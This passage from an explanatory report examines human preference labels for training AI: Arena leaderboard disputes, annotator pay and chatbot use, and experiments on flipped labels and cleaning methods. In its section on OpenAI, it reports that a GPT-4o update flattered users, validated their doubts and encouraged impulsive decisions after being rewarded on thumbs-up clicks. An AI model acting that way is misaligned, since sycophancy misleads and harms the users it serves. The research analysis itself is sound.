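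Llama 4 gave the critics a concrete example. Meta had entered a version customised to win human preferences but released a different version to the public. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also found that the best-known companies received more of the site's data. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena and the researchers disagreed about the total for open models, mostly because they counted different things. Arena's figure of 40.9% includes every model with public weights. The paper's 29.7% excludes fully open-source models, which it reports separately at 8.9%. Together, the two groups received 38.6%.

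Both sides have interests at stake. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena says any developer may test as many models as Arena has capacity for, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first reply did not address the main problem, that publishing only the best result encourages companies to game the leaderboard.

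Since September 2025, Arena has labelled models that it tested anonymously as "preliminary" after release until enough new votes come in. This deals with lucky scores, because the new votes are not part of the selection, but it doesn't stop a developer from tailoring a model to voters' tastes.

### When users' approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that approval can be badly misleading. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

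In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. Changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations may also have contributed. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery disappeared.

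Unlike a pairwise label, a thumbs-up doesn't compare an answer with an alternative. Suppose a user writes that they plan to leave their job tomorrow, the model calls the plan brave, and the user clicks thumbs-up. The click shows that the user liked this answer, but not whether they would have preferred one that asked about their savings. Most people also click nothing, and those who do click may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

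Even so, pairwise labels might not have prevented the problem. Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it overall, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The company doesn't report the side-by-side results separately, but Arena's voters, who always see two answers, also show a modest preference for the more agreeable one. Whether people give thumbs ratings or pairwise votes, they judge answers within moments of reading them, while the harm from bad advice may appear weeks later.

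Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to measure that would be to show people their conversations a month later and ask which answers they were glad to have received.

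Another approach is to observe what users do. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) based partly on signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes. These signals also need interpretation. One score gave agents credit for fixing a mistake after the user corrected them, so an agent that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula in September.

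### Pay and time in paid annotation

Arena's visitors vote without pay and can leave whenever they like. Paid annotators judge answers to other people's questions for hours at a time, and their income depends on finishing the work.

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and its partners surveyed 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and had 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The sample was not random, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covered many kinds of data work, so it gives only a rough idea of what people who compare answers earn.

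Interviews provide more detail about fewer people. In September 2025, the *Guardian* reported on contractors who rated answers from Google's AI products through a company called GlobalLogic. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for those with specialist knowledge. One rater said the time allowed per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although each answer was about 500 words long and needed fact-checking.

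At a normal reading speed, two answers of that length take about four minutes to read, which leaves 11 minutes for checking. That may be plenty of time to check advice on houseplants but far too little to check a summary of a medical trial. One rater's account is good evidence that such a limit existed, but not that it was typical or that it made the labels worse.

Mathematical models of pay and monitoring predict that annotators will take less care when extra care earns them nothing. A company that already uses time limits could test this in the field fairly simply, by giving a random half of its annotators 15 minutes and the other half 30, then comparing how often each group notices planted errors. Without random assignment, a drop in quality after a change in the limit could also come from harder tasks or experienced annotators leaving.

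### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Time pressure also gives annotators a reason to let an AI do the work. The best-known estimate of how many do so, now dated, comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text.

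In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the same three researchers and others estimated that AI use was around 30% on another summarising task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. In a 2025 study, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used AI to help them answer open-ended survey questions. Some participants may not have admitted it, so the true share could be higher.

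All three figures come from writing tasks, and the share for preference labels could be quite different. Choosing between two short answers takes one click, so a chatbot saves little effort. Comparing two long reports and explaining the choice takes much longer, but an annotator can paste both reports into a chatbot and get a verdict and a reason within seconds. When the annotator only clicks, there is also no writing style that could reveal chatbot use.

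The usual quality checks may not catch annotators who copy a chatbot's verdicts. Suppose 30% of annotators copy the same chatbot, and any two independent judges, human or AI, agree on 65% of comparisons. If two annotators are chosen at random, there is a 9% chance that both copy the chatbot and therefore always agree. This raises overall agreement from 65% to 68%, so the labels look slightly better even though part of the dataset no longer records human preferences. Annotators who use a chatbot may also do well on check items, because a strong model can spot most obvious errors.

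Check items would work better if they included pairs where popular chatbots choose the worse answer but careful people don't. A project would have to replace these pairs often, since each new model may get them right.

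## Training experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

To find out how much labelling errors affect what a model learns, researchers take an existing preference dataset and flip a known share of its labels, so that the rejected candidate becomes the chosen one. They then train a reward model or a language model on the altered data and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. They usually don't know how many of the original labels were already wrong.

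### Half the margin, nearly the same accuracy

Besides secretly swapping people's choices, Wu randomly flipped labels in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 training pairs. At each level of corruption, Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with 2 billion. Wu tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs, without changing their labels.

The first measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The second measure was accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with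 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to about the level of guessing.

With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model favoured a different answer from the original model in 11% of test pairs. Roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of 0.9 points. Some of the changes would have occurred anyway, since two training runs on identical labels also produce slightly different models.

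Much of the damage doesn't show up in accuracy, because a lead of 0.2 points counts as correct just as a lead of 1.1 does. Random flips shrink such leads but don't reverse them, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observed the same effect on four datasets in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as the share of flipped labels rose.

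Smaller margins do harm when the real differences between answers shrink but the reward model's biases do not. If every gap shrank by half, the order of the answers would stay the same, and a developer could double the scores. Suppose, however, that a reward model gives long answers 0.3 points they don't deserve. A better but shorter answer with a real lead of 1 point still wins, but if flipped labels reduce that lead to 0.25 points, the longer answer wins. Wu's results fit this explanation, since the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

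Developers also use reward models for harder tasks than choosing between two answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and had each reward model pick the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels was then used to score the picks. Picks by the model trained on unaltered labels scored 0.335 points higher than random picks, while picks by the model trained with half the labels flipped scored no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of answers it could choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

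The result at 50% is mainly a check that the test works, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer is better. The choice of judge also favours reward models that resemble the original one. People did not judge the selected answers, and Wu did not train a language model on the corrupted rewards.

Testing a reward model on more than two answers per request may reveal more of the damage from corrupted labels. In simulations, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that this made accuracy a better guide to how well the model picks the best of many answers, although the benefit soon levelled off. Testing on more answers did not help significantly when a language model was trained on the rewards.

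### Does a 10-point rise in errors cost 30 points?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reported much larger losses. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their language model had 770 million parameters and wrote summaries and chatbot replies. They took the correct labels from a reward model with 11 billion parameters and corrupted some of them. They also used this reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before DPO.

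*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as showing that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce alignment performance by 30%. However, in the cited study, 10 more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points only when more than 40% of labels were already wrong. When fewer than 30% were wrong, the same increase lowered it by less than 10 points.

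The damage accelerates as the error rate rises because training depends on how far correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Among 100 labels, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% reduces the surplus of correct labels from 80 to 60, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the surplus from 20 to zero. Even with 45% of labels wrong, training produced a model that won more than half of its contests.

Shen and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their reward models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped. These percentages make the models look better than they were, because random guessing is already right half the time. If a reward model is normally right 70% of the time, keeping 79% of that accuracy means being right 55% of the time, and random guessing would keep 71%. The lowest figure, 79%, came from the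 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's data. A version of Llama 2 that had already been trained as a chatbot, partly on the same data, kept 93%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 80.4% when random labels replaced a quarter of the originals, and to 75.7% when they replaced half. Random labels do less damage than the same number of flipped labels.

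These results are less contradictory than they look, because Gao and colleagues measured the quality of a language model's answers, whereas the other two studies measured how often a reward model ranked pairs correctly. Gao and colleagues also tested error rates close to 50%, where the steepest losses occur.

The training method may matter too. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on the same data, using two small language models. They either used a reward model to pick the best of 20 answers or trained the language model with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-5 judged the resulting answers better than the starting model's ordinary answers, with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped.

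| Language model | Data | Best of 20 answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Anthropic conversations | 80%, 78%, 70% | 85%, 80%, 70% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Reddit summaries | 79%, 76%, 69% | 72%, 65%, 56% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | Anthropic conversations | 63%, 56%, 44% | 75%, 68%, 58% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | Reddit summaries | 81%, 76%, 63% | 74%, 65%, 55% |

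With Llama, flipping 40% of the labels lowered performance by about 10 points when a reward model picked the answers and 16 points with DPO. With Qwen, performance fell by 17 to 20 points under either method. DPO is therefore not always more sensitive to flipped labels, and the choice of model can matter as much as the method.

The error rates in these studies are also not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues defined their uncorrupted labels as correct, while most of the others added flips to data that already contained mistakes. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset were already wrong. If the true figure is 12%, flipping a random 30% of all the labels leaves about 35% wrong.

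### When errors follow a pattern

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, which is their main weakness because people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous requests tend to produce more disagreement. Experiments with planted flaws also suggest that annotators' mistakes often favour long or confident answers, and a reward model can learn the same bias.

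Wu tested one pattern of label corruption by flipping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs left the reward margin largely intact, whereas flipping the small-margin pairs nearly eliminated it in both reward models. The smaller model's choice changed in 23% of test pairs when the large-margin labels were flipped and in 40% when the small-margin labels were.

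This is surprising, because a wrong label on an obvious pair seems more misleading than one on a close pair. Gao and colleagues also found no such difference when they compared random flips with two kinds of simulated error that are more common on close pairs. All three did similar harm at the same overall rate. Their simulated annotators did no worse than guessing on the closest pairs, so about half of those labels were still right. Wu reversed all the labels on the closest pairs, so the reward model was trained on labels that were consistently wrong. That may explain why those flips did so much damage, but it doesn't explain why reversing all the labels on the clearest pairs did so little.

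Xu and colleagues simulated labelling errors that depended on features such as answer length. On a dataset in which chosen and rejected answers differ greatly, flipping 10% of labels in this way cut the win rate of a model trained with ordinary DPO from 87% to 34%, but its accuracy at telling chosen from rejected answers fell only from 99% to 94%. On another dataset, flipping 40% of labels reduced accuracy from 68% to 52% but the win rate only from 67% to 64%. Errors of this kind can therefore be very harmful at low rates, though not always, and the change in accuracy can overstate or understate the damage to the win rate.

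### More labels, weights and filters

Any remedy for bad labels must assume something about which labels are bad. Majority voting, for example, assumes that annotators' mistakes are mostly independent, and it spends part of the budget on repeat labels instead of new items. *Clean or Annotate* (2021), a study of classification, makes the comparison fair by using 12,000 labels either to cover 12,000 items once or to cover 4,000 items three times. Researchers could use the same design to compare reward models.

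Another option is to give more weight to reliable annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and the true preferences together. The method guesses the true preference for each pair and calculates how often each annotator matches those guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *RE-PO* (2025) similarly estimates a reliability for each of 227 annotators in MultiPref. Most score close to fully reliable, and a smaller group scores well below that. Low reliability here means disagreeing with the preferences inferred from everyone's labels, so a careful annotator with unusual tastes can look careless.

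Filtering removes suspicious pairs. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap between the two candidates' scores. This improved results when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help with random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs, and very strict filters made results worse. The filter used the reward model that defined the correct answers, which a real project wouldn't have.

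Close pairs can still be worth labelling, because a model may learn more from them when the labels are right. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, on a limited budget, it was better to label pairs for which the model predicted only a small difference in reward. However, the labels came from a simulated annotator, and the study did not account for people making more mistakes on close pairs.

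*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One of the best scored each pair with six reward models and removed the pair if most of them gave the higher score to the response labelled worse. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave a language model trained on each version of the data.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove disputed labels | Flip disputed labels |
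|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable. Many contained greetings, vague questions or requests that left out necessary information. Flipping the label cannot fix a bad request, and some of the labels were already right. A reward model also judged the results, so part of the gain may come from removing human preferences that differ from reward models' scores. The researchers had no known correct labels, so they could not measure how many of the removed labels were wrong.

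Other researchers have had more success with flipping labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that flipping the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength improved a reward model. In *RLTHF* (2025), flipping the 20–25% of labels that conflicted with a model's judgements improved the win rates of language models trained with DPO. Flipping can help only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, and removing a correct label does less harm than flipping it.

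### What dropping disputed pairs does to a minority

In an example from Wang and colleagues, four annotators gave preferences of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response and positive numbers the second. The three most similar labels (−1, 2 and 3) span four points, so Nvidia's filtering rule discards the pair.

Such a rule can remove careless labels, but it also distorts real differences in taste. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a detailed answer, 40% always prefer a brief one, and nobody makes mistakes. Three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, and the project keeps only unanimous pairs. All three prefer the detailed answer in 21.6% of cases and the brief one in 6.4%. The project therefore discards 72% of its pairs, and the detailed answer wins 77% of the rest. A reward model trained on them would learn a score gap three times as large as the true one.

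A developer can preserve a 60–40 split among annotators by treating each annotator's label as a separate training example, as Zhang and colleagues did in some of their experiments. However, this also keeps the careless labels.

### Correcting the training formula

Instead of removing labels, a developer can change the penalty used in training to allow for errors. If p is the reward model's probability for the annotator's choice and f is the assumed share of flipped labels, the corrected penalty is

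−log((1 − f)p + f(1 − p))

With f = 0.05, this is the adjustment Christiano and colleagues made for random answers. It limits the effect of a single careless label.

The loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose is equivalent to this formula with a single f for the whole dataset. With Llama on Reddit summaries, it raised the reward model's win rate from 69% to 78% when 40% of labels were flipped, and from 79% to 83% with no added flips. The corresponding change to DPO raised its win rate from 56% to 77% with 40% flips and from 72% to 86% with none. The gain for DPO was large even without added flips, so the correction may both undo labelling errors and stop the model from fitting its training pairs too closely.

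Their theory assumes that every pair has one answer that everyone should prefer. If people's tastes differ, the formula can count the minority's preferences as errors. With f = 0.2, an observed split of 75 to 25 becomes an estimated 92 to 8.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate f for each pair from features such as answer length. In the dataset with very different answers, their method achieved a win rate of 79% with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 27% for ordinary DPO and 54% for the best competing method. With no added flips, it achieved 89%, only two points above ordinary DPO. The test with large gains favoured the method, because the simulated errors depended strongly on answer length, which the method uses to estimate f. Human errors may depend on features that the method does not measure.

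### People and AI checking labels together

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI cleaned 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People carefully checked a small set, and AI models labelled others using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team then trained a reward model, found human-checked pairs it got wrong, and collected more pairs like them. After eight rounds, software filtered the remaining data without further human checks. The team kept about 26 million pairs.

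The team tested parts of this process separately. When AI models checked labels without human examples, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by only 0.1 points. Adding similar human-checked examples raised it by a further 0.9 points. In an earlier version of the project, training on 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model.

How people checked the labels mattered even more. The table shows the results when annotators worked with different amounts of help.

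| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No human-checked pairs added | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs for each version. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is far too large to be chance, and is good evidence that annotators give more useful labels when they can check facts and run code. Annotators had to make the final decision themselves, though some may still have adopted a chatbot's opinion. The benchmarks measure agreement with their own labels, so they can't show whether the process removed legitimate minority preferences.

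Liu, Zeng and colleagues also flipped some of the discarded labels and added those pairs back. This raised the average score of their largest model from 85.8 to 88.6. Because these checks relied partly on human-verified examples, they may have identified wrong labels more accurately than the votes in Yeh and Li's study did.

A similar design could measure how much real mistakes harm a reward model. Researchers could have annotators label the same pairs twice, once at normal speed and once with plenty of time and sources to check, and train a reward model on each set. They could train a third on the careful labels after randomly flipping as many of them as were wrong in the quick set. If the model trained on the quick labels did worse than the third, human mistakes would be more harmful than the same number of random flips.
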